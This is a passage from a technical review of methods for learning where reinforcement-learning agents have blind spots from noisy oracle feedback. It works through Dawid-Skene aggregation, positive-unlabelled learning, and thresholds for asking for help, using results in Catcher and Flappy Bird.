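Scores are comparable only under the same standard, because the strict and lenient standards define different sets of blind spots. Differences across a row therefore don't show that leniency made demonstrations worse and corrections better. In the example with 100 states, a predictor that flags all 30 mismatches has an F1 of 1 under the strict standard. Under the lenient standard, the same predictor still has 100% recall, but its precision is 20%, so its F1 is 0.33.

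Under the strict standard, mismatch and acceptability labels should be the same except where actions tie, and their scores differ by at most 0.024, for demonstrations on unseen observations. Corrections also score about the same as demonstrations, as expected if a strict oracle keeps the agent on the oracle's own path. Random states score above 0.99, while the three methods in which someone performs the task score below 0.5. Since action-mismatch noise is almost absent here, this gap must come from which states the feedback covers.

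Under the lenient standard, mismatch labels contain more false alarms, yet they did no worse than acceptability labels in any comparison. Removing the false alarms appears to have made the predictor worse. On random states, mismatch labels scored 0.837 and acceptability labels 0.825 for seen observations, a smaller difference than some under the strict standard, where the labels were nearly identical. The gap was wider for unseen observations, at 0.833 against 0.700. On demonstrations, mismatch labels scored 0.209 against 0.084 for seen observations and 0.274 against 0.152 for unseen ones.

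Corrections scored 0.636 on seen observations, much better than either kind of demonstration. This fits the idea that a lenient overseer lets the agent reach more informative states. Unreviewed demonstrations were the better of the two kinds, but their score of 0.209 was still poor.

### Why more false labels did not mean worse scores

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the result for reviewed demonstrations to a shortage of 1s. Under the lenient standard, blind spots are mainly near bad fruit and other serious dangers, which neither kind of demonstration covers well. Review then changes most of the remaining 1s to 0s, because the agent's actions at a safe distance are acceptable even when they differ from the oracle's. The labels are more accurate, but they make blind spots look rarer than they are in the world where the agent will act.

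The oracle's strictness matters because the method uses the labels to estimate what share of observations are blind spots. A statistical step combines the labels for each observation to produce this estimate, and the method then sets the predictor's alarm threshold so that it flags about that share. If the estimate is too low, the predictor will miss many blind spots even if it ranks the observations well.

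False alarms in the labels can raise a predictor's F1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observations are blind spots, but the reviewed labels lead to an estimate of only 10. The predictor then flags 10 observations, and even if all of them are blind spots, its recall is 10% and its F1 is 0.18. If the unreviewed labels contain enough false alarms to raise the estimate to 100, the predictor flags 100 observations. If only 30 of those are blind spots and the other 70 are false alarms, its precision and recall are both 30% and its F1 is 0.30.

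The false alarms help in this example because they make up for the blind spots that the demonstrations did not cover, but the two errors need not be similar in size. With fewer harmless disagreements, the estimate might still be too low, and with many more, the predictor would flag most of the world. A designer who knew the true share of blind spots could set the threshold without relying on false labels to correct it.

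The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the statistical step also treats the two kinds of label differently. For acceptability labels, it assumes that a safe observation can never receive a 1. The table also gives no margins of error. A direct test would give the predictor the true share of blind spots and then compare the two kinds of label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues supplied the true share in a 2020 experiment, but they used it to compare the optimal oracle with the one that picks at random among acceptable actions. They also do not separately explain the gap on unseen random states, where poor coverage by the oracle cannot be the cause.

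The results with the random oracle are further evidence that more noise does not always mean worse learning. The random oracle caused more false alarms than the optimal one, yet after 50,000 labels the predictor's F1 on seen observations was 0.628 with the random oracle and 0.134 with the optimal one. (The 0.134 appears to come from the same arrangement that scored 0.209 in the earlier table, so small differences between experiments deserve little weight.) Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the errors were spread. The optimal oracle always agreed with the agent in some safe observations and often disagreed in others, so the labels varied from one safe observation to another. The random oracle disagreed some of the time in all of them, which made their labels more uniform and easier to tell apart from those of blind spots.

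## Estimating which mismatches are real errors from repeated labels

An agent that meets the same observation many times can collect many labels for it. Even if no single mismatch proves anything, the share of mismatches may still separate blind spots from safe observations. Suppose the oracle differs from the agent in 30% of encounters with a safe observation and in 80% of encounters with a blind spot. An observation with 40 mismatches in 50 labels is almost certainly a blind spot. But the agent doesn't know these percentages in advance, and it can't calculate them separately for safe observations and blind spots because it doesn't yet know which observations are which.

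Ramakrishnan and colleagues get around this with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates the percentages and the classes together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when the patients' true answers were unknown. The original version gives each labeller a separate table of error rates (*Online Crowdsourcing*, 2015). The blind-spot version needs only one table because all the labels come from the same oracle.

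### The two alternating steps

For each observation i, the agent counts the labels it has received: n_i0 is the number of 0s and n_i1 the number of 1s. The observation belongs to one of two classes, safe or blind spot, and the algorithm estimates the probability L_ij that observation i belongs to class j. It also estimates the prior, α_j, which is the share of all observations in class j, and a table Ψ, in which Ψ_jm is the chance that an observation in class j receives the label m. With the percentages above, the table would be:

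| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Blind spot | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The algorithm starts with a rough guess at each observation's class, based on its average label. An observation with three 1s among five labels starts with a 60% chance of being a blind spot. The formulas would fit the data equally well if the two classes swapped names, but this starting point attaches the name "blind spot" to the observations with more 1s.

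In the first step, the algorithm treats these probabilities as correct and uses them to calculate the table and the prior. For N observations,

Ψ_jm = Σ_i L_ij n_im / Σ_i L_ij (n_i0 + n_i1)

α_j = Σ_i L_ij / N.

This is ordinary counting, except that each observation is split between the classes. An observation with a 60% chance of being a blind spot counts as 0.6 of a blind spot and 0.4 of a safe observation. If it has three 1s, it adds 1.8 to the count of 1s in the blind-spot row and 1.2 to the count in the safe row.

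In the second step, the algorithm treats the table and the prior as correct and recalculates the class of each observation:

L_ij = α_j Ψ_j0^(n_i0) Ψ_j1^(n_i1) / Σ_q α_q Ψ_q0^(n_i0) Ψ_q1^(n_i1).

The numerator is the prior probability of class j times the probability of the observed labels given that class. The denominator sums this product over both classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

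This procedure is a case of expectation maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene's abstract describes as "slow but sure". However, *Online Crowdsourcing* notes that EM is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where small changes to the estimates no longer improve the fit. It may therefore miss a quite different set of estimates that fits better.

### Three mismatches out of five

Suppose the algorithm has converged to the table above and a 20% prior for blind spots, and an observation has received three 1s and two 0s. For a blind spot, the prior times the probability of these labels is 0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.0041. For a safe observation, it is 0.8 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.0106. The chance that the observation is a blind spot is therefore 0.0041 / (0.0041 + 0.0106), or about 28%.

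A majority vote would classify the same observation as a blind spot because three of its five labels are 1s. The vote doesn't account for how rare blind spots are or how common harmless mismatches are. With four 1s and one 0, the chance of a blind spot rises to 78%, and the two methods agree.

Each 1 multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A match is therefore slightly stronger evidence of safety than a mismatch is of danger. If the two rates of 1s were closer together, say 0.5 and 0.6, each label would be weaker evidence and the agent would need many more labels.

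The algorithm also cannot work out the table if each observation has too few labels. With mismatch labels, it must estimate three unknowns: the prior, the rate of 1s for safe observations and the rate of 1s for blind spots. One label per observation gives it only one number, the overall share of 1s. Two labels give it two numbers (the share of observations with one 1 and the share with two), and three labels give it three, which is enough in principle.

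Results for more general label noise are similar. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify error rates that vary from case to case, provided the labels are "informative". With two classes, safe and dangerous cases must have different probabilities of receiving a 1. Mismatch labels fail this condition in safe states where two fixed policies always differ, because the label there is always 1, as it is for a dangerous action. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops the condition, but its requirement is less optimistic.

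### When one label settles the matter

With acceptability labels, half of the table is known in advance because a safe observation can never receive a 1. The algorithm in the 2018 paper therefore fixes the safe row at 100% for label 0 and 0% for label 1. A single 1 then reduces the product for "safe" to zero, so the observation is certainly a blind spot, regardless of the prior or how many 0s it has received.

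The 0s still leave some doubt. If 20% of observations are blind spots and a blind spot produces a 1 in 30% of encounters, the chance that an observation with five 0s is a blind spot is

0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8),

or about 4%.

With mismatch labels, an observation from either class can receive either label, so the algorithm has to estimate the safe row as well. It has no observations already known to be safe or dangerous, so it can only look for two groups with different rates of 1s and assume they correspond to the two classes.

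The algorithm outputs an estimated class and a confidence for each observation in the feedback. To extend these estimates to other observations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and gave more weight to examples with higher confidence. They also oversampled the blind spots so the classifier could not do well by calling everything safe. They held back 30% of the data to set the alarm threshold using the algorithm's prior.

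### Comparison with simpler methods

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives in Catcher. One chose each observation's class by majority vote. The other passed every label to the classifier as a separate example. The classifier was otherwise the same. They measured F1 on observations that appeared in the feedback, weighting each observation by how often the agent's own policy visits it and averaging over 25 runs.

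| Source of mismatch labels | Oracle | Dawid-Skene against majority vote | Dawid-Skene against no aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | Strict | Much better | Much better |
| Random states | Lenient | Much better | Much better |
| Demonstrations | Strict | Better | Better |
| Demonstrations | Lenient | About the same | Much better |

On random states, the majority vote classed most observations as safe. It missed blind spots because of the missing feature, whereas in the earlier example it raised a false alarm. Suppose an observation on the right of the screen is a blind spot, but the fruit is bad only 30% of the time. With a strict oracle, the agent matches the oracle whenever the fruit is good, so only 30% of the labels are 1s and the majority vote is "safe". The Dawid-Skene algorithm can estimate that blind spots produce 1s 30% of the time and that safe observations rarely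 do, so it can treat even a minority of 1s as a sign of a blind spot.

Without aggregation, the main problem was a poor estimate of how common blind spots are. If 40% of observations are blind spots and 30% of the labels for each are 1s, only 12% of all labels are 1s. A classifier that receives the labels one by one will estimate that 12% of observations are blind spots and set its threshold accordingly.

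The weakest result came from demonstrations by a lenient oracle, which had the most harmless mismatches and the poorest coverage of danger. On these, the algorithm was no better than a vote. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the number of safe observations with mismatch labels, which the algorithm could not fully identify as safe without examples whose true labels were known. They report similar trends in Flappy Bird.

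### Two kinds of safe observation

The algorithm has only one row for safe observations, so it assumes they all produce mismatches at the same rate. Natarajan and colleagues' correction makes the same assumption, which *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) describes as the most widely used in label-noise research.

In Catcher, an oracle that always takes the best action breaks this assumption. Its actions always match the agent's on the left half of the screen. On the right half, both blind spots and safe observations in which a distant fruit may be bad produce a mixture of matches and mismatches.

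For example, suppose there are 100 observations with many labels each. Fifty are safe and never produce a mismatch, 30 are safe and produce mismatches 40% of the time, and 20 are blind spots that produce mismatches 50% of the time. If the algorithm separated the true classes, it would have to give all 80 safe observations their average mismatch rate of 15%, which is too high for the first 50 and too low for the other 30. The data fit much better if it puts the first 50 observations in one class, with a rate of 0%, and the remaining 50 in the other, with a rate of 44%. It then misclassifies 30 safe observations as blind spots and estimates that half of all observations are blind spots, when the true figure is 20%.

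Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this split, in which the algorithm separated observations that never had a mismatch from all the others. More labels do not fix it, because they also make the difference between 0% and 40% clearer. With a third class, the algorithm could keep the three groups apart, but someone would still have to work out whether the middle group was safe, because the labels show only that its mismatch rate is 40%.

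### A demonstrator who varies

The random oracle in the 2020 experiment removes this pattern because it picks any acceptable action. Its choice sometimes differs from the agent's even on the left half of the screen, so all safe observations produce some mismatches.

Blind spots still produce more mismatches, because every unacceptable action gives a mismatch. Suppose a safe observation has three acceptable actions, which gives a mismatch rate of 67%. A blind spot may have the same three acceptable actions when the fruit is good, but always produce a mismatch when it is bad. If the fruit is bad half the time, the blind spot's mismatch rate is 83%.

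Such a difference takes many labels to detect. With five labels, the safe observation has 3.3 mismatches on average and the blind spot 4.2, so chance often reverses their order. With 50 labels, the averages are 33 and 42, and a reversal is much less likely. In the experiment, the algorithm was less accurate with the random oracle when it had few labels, and more accurate when it had many.

The table gives the results in Catcher after 50,000 labels. Aggregation accuracy is the share of observations that the Dawid-Skene algorithm classified correctly. For the last two columns, the agent played the game and asked the oracle for the best action whenever the predictor raised an alarm. The fully trained agent had learned the best policy for the simulator, while the other agent's training stopped early.

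| Oracle | Agent | Aggregation accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Share of moves with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fully trained | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Random | Fully trained | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Stopped early | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Random | Stopped early | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

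For the fully trained agent, the random oracle raised aggregation accuracy from 0.477 to 0.929. The first figure is below the 0.5 expected from guessing at random between two classes. If blind spots were a minority, calling every observation safe would also have been more accurate.

The final predictor also improved. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the alarm threshold. AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen blind spot higher than a randomly chosen safe observation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.6 with the optimal oracle and 0.96 with the random one.

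Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The predictor ranked observations well, but the algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were. The method therefore set a very high alarm threshold, and the agent went ahead in many places where it should have asked for help. The reward also fell as the number of labels grew, because the algorithm became more confident in its classes while its estimate of the prior dropped.

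When blind spots are rare, an algorithm can be highly accurate and still estimate the prior badly. Suppose 10 of 100 observations are blind spots and the algorithm finds only three of them, with no false alarms. It is right about 93 observations, but it estimates that 3% are blind spots when the true share is 10%. The seven blind spots it misses lower its accuracy by only seven percentage points, though they are the errors that matter most for safety.

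To check that the prior was responsible, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the method the true share of blind spots. With the same prior for both, the agent that learned from the random oracle earned a much greater reward than the one that learned from the optimal oracle. This suggests that varied demonstrations are better for ranking observations, and that the loss of reward came from the threshold.

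A real agent would not know the true share, so they also tried mixing optimal and varied demonstrations. The agent used 33% of its label budget for optimal demonstrations, which served only to estimate the prior. It used the other 67% for varied demonstrations, which served to estimate the classes and train the predictor. This gave a much higher reward than varied demonstrations alone.

The mixture works partly because optimal demonstrations lead the algorithm to count many safe observations as blind spots, as in the example where it estimated 50% instead of 20%. This makes the prior cautious but inaccurate. The method also needs an oracle that can act optimally in some demonstrations and vary its choices in others. A simulated oracle can be programmed to do this, but a person may not know which of several good actions is best, or may always choose the same one out of habit.

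### An agent whose safe actions never match

When training stopped early, mismatches became more common everywhere, and many safe observations never produced a match with the optimal oracle. The algorithm now separated observations that had only mismatches from all the others. Its accuracy fell to 0.388, and it estimated that blind spots were very common.

The agent responded by asking for help in 51.2% of its moves and earned 53.9, the highest reward in the table. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this reward to caution, since the agent avoided danger by asking far more often than necessary. The two agents' rewards are also not strictly comparable. In Catcher, the agent with less training scores higher even if it never asks, because its mistakes sometimes keep it away from bad fruit.

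With the random oracle, no observation always mismatches, because the oracle sometimes takes the agent's inferior action itself. Accuracy rose to 0.944, but the estimated prior was too low again, and the agent queried in only 9% of its moves. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that performance was better with both changes than with either alone. In their table, this is true of aggregation accuracy, but the F1 scores were higher when only the oracle varied, and the reward was higher when only the agent had less training.

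### Treating matches as known safe cases

In a fully observed state, a match with a faultless oracle proves that the agent's action is acceptable. The Dawid-Skene algorithm doesn't use this fact when applied to mismatch labels, but methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data start from this kind of evidence. Bekker and Davis's (2018) survey of these methods, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient without a diagnosis of diabetes may not have the disease or may never have been tested for it.

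For mismatch labels, the "positive" class is the safe one. Matches are known positives, and mismatches are unlabelled cases that may be safe or dangerous. The learner no longer treats a mismatch as proof of an error, but it needs another way to find the errors among the mismatches.

The usual way is to assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random". They write e(x) for the chance that a positive case x has a label, and the assumption is that e(x) equals the same constant, c, for every positive case. Here, e(x) is the chance that the oracle matches the agent's action in a safe state, or 1 − f for that state. If c is the same everywhere, then

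Pr(match | x) = c × Pr(safe | x).

An agent can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict matches and divide its output by c. For example, if f is 0.3, then c is 0.7, and a predicted match rate of 35% means the state has a 50% chance of being safe. The corresponding mismatch rate is 65%, the same cutoff that Natarajan and colleagues' correction gives for f = 0.3. The two approaches agree because both assume a constant error rate.

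The learner also needs a value for c. Bekker and Davis explain that the data alone do not determine it, because a shortage of labelled positives may mean either that positives are rare or that few of them have labels. One solution is to find a region that contains only positives and measure the share with labels there. This fails in Catcher if the left half of the screen is used as that region. The left half is entirely safe, but an optimal oracle matches the agent every time there, so the measured value of c would be 1. That value implies that safe actions always match, so the learner would count every mismatch on the right as dangerous.

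As the example shows, mismatches are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, because the chance of a match depends on how many acceptable actions are available in a state and which of them the oracle prefers. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe that most real data of this kind have some selection bias, often because people label the more obvious positives first. Their experiments show that allowing for this bias improves the classifier, even when the labelling process is unknown. However, Bekker and Davis point out that this correction requires further assumptions.

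One such assumption is that positives are less likely to have labels if they resemble negatives. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) reports good results for its method on data with this pattern, where an almost certain positive is about 1.8 times as likely to have a label as one with even odds. But harmless disagreement can follow the opposite pattern. Waiting behind the lorry on an empty motorway is clearly safe, yet it will never match an expert who always overtakes. On a narrow mountain bend, where only one action is safe, a competent agent will always match the expert, even though the danger is much closer. If a safe state never produces a match, e(x) is 0, so dividing by it is impossible.

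### Looking for cases unlike the demonstrations

Some methods work without a random sample of positives. They first pick out unlabelled cases very different from every known positive, treat them as reliable negatives, and then train a classifier on the known positives and these negatives. Bekker and Davis note that these two-step methods rely on separability, meaning that some rule could tell the classes apart perfectly, and on smoothness, meaning that similar cases usually belong to the same class.

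Peng and Billard (2024) apply this idea to robots in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. In one task, a robot arm must reach a target without passing near or over some cups that it hasn't been told about. It treats every state in the human's demonstrations as safe, then generates its own trajectories, whose states are unlabelled. Peng and Billard reject the random-sample assumption because it would require the robot and the human to visit the safe parts of the space in similar proportions, which they consider potentially unrealistic.

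For each of its own states, the robot calculates the average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states. If this distance is greater than a threshold, d_r, the robot treats the state as a reliable example of danger. The value of d_r determines how cautious the robot is. Peng and Billard note that at d_r = 0 the robot would class nearly every state the human did not visit as forbidden, which is close to treating every mismatch as an error. They admit that a good value can be hard to choose.

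Their method also has a filter that could remove some harmless disagreements. The robot knows the task's reward but not the hidden constraint, so it keeps only trajectories that earn clearly more than the human's, on the assumption that a skilled human would have taken the more rewarding route if it had been allowed. In the motorway example, waiting behind the lorry earns less than overtaking, so the filter would discard it. In four simulated and robotic environments, the method recovered constraints more accurately than the alternatives and led to safer policies.

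This approach would have trouble with blind spots, because it needs features that separate safe cases from dangerous ones. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that separability fails when the available features do not determine the class. In Catcher, the oracle moves under good fruit on the right side of the screen. These states look the same to the agent as those under bad fruit, so the demonstrations would make the most dangerous position seem safe. For the same reason, a match no longer proves that an observation is safe, and the agent would have to give up the certainty that the method starts from.

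*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), a benchmark study, found that many of these methods use known negatives to choose between versions of a model, although none would be available in a real application. Getting known negatives for a safety predictor requires asking the oracle which of the agent's actions were unacceptable. The study also notes that the unlabelled cases can have a different mix of classes from the population, as happens with mismatches. In the earlier example, 95% of states were safe, but only 85% of mismatches came from safe states, because many safe states had produced matches instead. A learner that treated the mismatches as a representative sample of all states would overestimate the proportion that are unsafe.

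## What the noise does when the agent must decide whether to ask for help

Once the safety predictor has estimated the risk of an action, the agent must either take that action or ask the oracle for a better one. Asking uses the oracle's time, while going ahead may lead to an error. Let p be the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a query. Going ahead costs pC on average, so the agent should ask when

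pC > c, or p > c/C.

If an error carries a penalty of 20 and a query carries a penalty of 1, the car should ask only when the risk of error exceeds 5%. Suppose that waiting behind the lorry carries a true risk of 2%. Waiting without asking has an expected penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for a query, so the car should not ask. But if the expert would have acted differently in 30% of these situations, and the car treats that mismatch rate as its risk, it calculates an expected penalty of 6 and asks.

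Horvitz, a co-author of the blind-spot papers, had already used such a threshold in an office program. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, which scans emails and offers to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimates the probability that the user wants an appointment and compares the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. Plotted against this probability, the two utilities are straight lines that cross at the threshold. In the driving example, asking has a utility of −1 whatever the risk p, and going ahead has a utility of −20p, so the lines cross at p = 0.05.

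The rule assumes that the oracle's answer is always acceptable. For fallible experts, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends deferring when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) equivalently requires the expert to reduce the expected loss by more than the consultation fee. If the oracle's answers are unacceptable 1% of the time, the car's threshold rises from 5% to 6%.

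Action-mismatch noise changes the decision only when the threshold for asking lies between the true risk and the mismatch rate. If the penalty for an error were 100, the threshold would be 1%, and the car should ask even at a risk of 2%. If the penalty were only 2, the threshold would be 50%, and the car would go ahead whether it used the true risk or the mismatch rate.

An agent could correct for the noise if it knew f, the chance of a mismatch when its action is acceptable. If m is the mismatch rate in a group of similar, fully observed states, the risk is (m − f)/(1 − f). When m is 30% and f is 28.6%, this gives the true risk of 2%. But if the agent underestimates f by 2.6 percentage points, at 26%, it calculates a risk of 5.4% and asks for help, which it would not do at 2%.

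### The price in human attention

Over 1,000 moves that each carry a 2% risk of error, an agent that never asks for help makes about 20 errors, for a total penalty of 400. Asking every time brings a penalty of 1,000, because the agent makes 50 queries for every error prevented, and under these penalties preventing an error is worth only 20 queries.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a method meant to reduce this burden by using action mismatches to learn when to ask for help. In states where a human has acted, AIM trains a score towards −1 for the human's action. It also trains the score towards +1 for the agent's action if that action differs from the human's by more than a set tolerance. A second training step spreads these scores to states in which the human has not intervened. The agent asks for help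 when the score of its intended action is above a threshold, and the human keeps control until the agent's action is within the tolerance of the human's.

Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in human take-over cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help when the agent is uncertain. They observed that an agent with a fixed uncertainty threshold kept asking for help where it was already competent.

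Mismatches work as a signal for when to ask for help in AIM because its agent also learns to imitate the human, and it stops asking as the two come to agree. A car trained this way would ask for help behind the lorry only until it had learned to overtake, so the human would spend some time teaching it a harmless preference. The agents in the blind-spot experiments keep the same policy throughout, so a harmless disagreement can trigger a query every time the situation recurs.

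In theory, an agent that learns from the answers can become largely self-sufficient even when some errors are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues drop that assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) and let the agent consult a mentor. They prove that the agent's number of queries and its regret, or shortfall in reward, can both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so the average number of queries per step falls towards zero. Their agent has to transfer what it learns between similar states, which is risky when an ambulance and a white car look the same.

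### Rewards and queries in Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues set their alarm threshold to match the estimated share of blind spots, rather than by weighing the consequences of errors against those of unnecessary queries. They describe the resulting predictors as giving the two equal weight. They suggest choosing a different threshold where errors are more serious, and leave a full comparison of the consequences to future work.

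Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the predictors by letting the agent play as in the Catcher tests. At each alarm, it asked the oracle for the best action, then resumed its own policy. The table compares the results in Flappy Bird with those of agents that always or never asked. The rewards include no penalty for queries.

| Feedback | Strict: reward | Strict: moves with a query | Lenient: reward | Lenient: moves with a query |
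|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstration | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstration | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Correction | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

Under the strict standard, reviewed demonstrations and corrections each recovered about half of what the agent lost by never asking for help, and unreviewed demonstrations recovered a little over a third. The agent asked for help on at most a quarter of its moves. Under the lenient standard, the agent did much worse with reviewed demonstrations than with unreviewed ones. Removing the false alarms cut its requests for help from 23% of moves to 5%, and its reward fell from −186 to −373.

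The table has no margins of error, but the strict results give a rough idea of the variation. A strict oracle leaves almost no false alarms for review to remove, yet the two kinds of demonstration still differ by 47 points. The gap under the lenient standard is 187 points, four times as large. Reviewed demonstrations also scored 57 points below never asking, but that is not much more than 47. The results are therefore good evidence that review did harm, and weaker evidence that the agent would have been better off never asking.

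Under the lenient standard, corrections led to a higher reward than either kind of demonstration, and to fewer queries than unreviewed demonstrations. Always asking earned 138 points more than corrections but required queries in another 86% of moves. Corrections are better than always asking if the penalty for each additional 1% of moves with a query is more than about 1.6 points.

### Why more accurate labels made the agent worse

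The trouble in Flappy Bird begins well before the bird is in danger. As the bird approaches a copper pipe, the oracle demonstrates flying low, while the agent would climb. A single upward move does little harm at that point, so the lenient oracle accepts it during the review, and the label changes from 1 to 0. When the agent later plays by itself, it climbs without asking for help and ends up flying high, where it incurs the large penalties. No demonstration went there, so the predictor has no labels to signal the danger.

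Without the review, the label stays at 1. The agent asks for help at the start of the approach, and the oracle keeps the bird low. The false alarm keeps the agent out of states that the demonstrations did not cover.

The same thing happened in Catcher, where the harmless mismatches occurred while a bad fruit was still far from the paddle. With the unreviewed labels, the agent asked for help in these states, and the oracle told it to move away. After the review, the agent treated the states as safe and approached the fruit until it reached what Ramakrishnan and colleagues call "unknown territory". Under the strict standard, the review left the mismatches labelled as unacceptable, so the agent asked for help in the same states with or without the review.

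A mismatch label is unreliable evidence of danger, but it marks a point where the agent would depart from the oracle's route, which is useful to know if the predictor has no labels beyond that point. Not every departure warrants a query, though. In Catcher, the agent's departure leads towards a bad fruit, but a car that stays behind the lorry only arrives a little later.

The advantage of corrections differed between the two games. In Catcher, with a lenient oracle, corrections led to fewer queries than unreviewed demonstrations but also to a lower reward. The oracle had always steered the agent away before it reached the most dangerous states, so the predictor had no information about those states when a game began near one.

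### What happens after an accepted action

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the failure of reviewed demonstrations to missing data. The acceptance rule may be a further cause, which they do not discuss. Their oracle judges an action by the reward that would follow if every later action were optimal, but the agent follows its own policy unless it asks for help. The oracle can therefore be right to accept an action even when the agent's own later actions would lead to disaster.

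A simplified version of Catcher shows how this can happen. Suppose a bad fruit is six steps to the side of the paddle and will land after six moves. After each move, the reward is the distance between them, minus 100 if the paddle is directly beneath the fruit. The best policy is to move away every time, which earns 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 57. The agent moves closer every time and earns 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 100 = −85.

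The table gives the value loss of each of the agent's moves, as calculated by an oracle that assumes optimal play afterwards.

| Moves left | Distance before the move | Value loss of moving closer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 102 |

An oracle with a cutoff of 15 accepts the first five moves and rejects only the last. Each judgement is correct under the oracle's assumption, because the paddle can still escape after any of the first five moves. But the agent will not escape by itself, and the six losses add up to 142, the difference between 57 and −85.

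The oracle judges the first move differently if it assumes that the agent will continue with its own policy. Moving closer then gives a total of −85, while moving away once and then resuming the approach gives 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 27. The difference of 112 is far above the cutoff, so the oracle would reject the first move.

The right assumption depends on whether anything will stop the agent later. If the predictor reliably raises an alarm before the sixth move, the first five are fairly harmless. The review in effect assumes such a rescue, but the reviewed demonstrations contain few states with the paddle next to a bad fruit, so a predictor trained on them is unlikely to raise the alarm in time.

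A rare query may also achieve little, because the oracle supplies only one action. If the agent asks once when the paddle is six steps from the fruit, the oracle moves it to seven, and the agent then starts back towards the fruit. This may partly explain why queries in 5% of moves brought no benefit in Flappy Bird. Timing matters even more when an action cannot be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that such an action can rule out later courses that would have succeeded, which makes it more valuable to defer in time.

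### Carrying labels forward

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing labels. The first added labels for the dangerous states that corrections never reach. To find out how much those states mattered, they let the agent run without interruption in the real-world version of Catcher while the oracle labelled its actions. The resulting predictor led to a much higher reward than one trained on ordinary corrections. Nobody could safely collect data this way outside a simulation, so the experiment served only as a comparison.

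The safe alternative is to predict where the agent would have gone. The method uses the corrections data to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. When the oracle labels an action unacceptable, the method follows the agent's likely path for a few steps and applies the same label to each predicted observation. For example, if the oracle stops the paddle two steps from a bad fruit, the positions one step away and directly beneath the fruit also receive a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest reducing the label's weight with each step so that it could be applied further along the path.

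In Catcher, the additional labels brought the reward close to that of the uninterrupted runs. In Flappy Bird, the agent trained on ordinary corrections had asked for help on about 15% of its moves and earned far less than an agent that always asked. The additional labels narrowed that gap.

The method can also create new false alarms, because the agent may pass from an unacceptable action into a safe state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a slightly over-cautious agent as long as such cases are few. These false alarms at least occur on the agent's predicted path after a real error, whereas mismatches occur wherever the two policies differ. But a propagated 1 is a prediction rather than the oracle's judgement. If the Dawid-Skene step still treats a single 1 as proof, one wrong prediction is enough to mark a safe observation as a blind spot.

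Later work measured how far such labels can usefully extend. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains the agent's policy rather than a separate safety predictor. When a human intervenes, the method, PPL, assumes that the human would prefer the same correction in each of the next L predicted states. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as L increased from 2 to 4, but further increases helped less and eventually did harm. The best horizon was about 0.4 seconds, since the simulator runs ten steps per second.

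Their theoretical analysis explains the trade-off. It bounds the gap between the human's expected reward and the agent's by a quantity that grows in proportion to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

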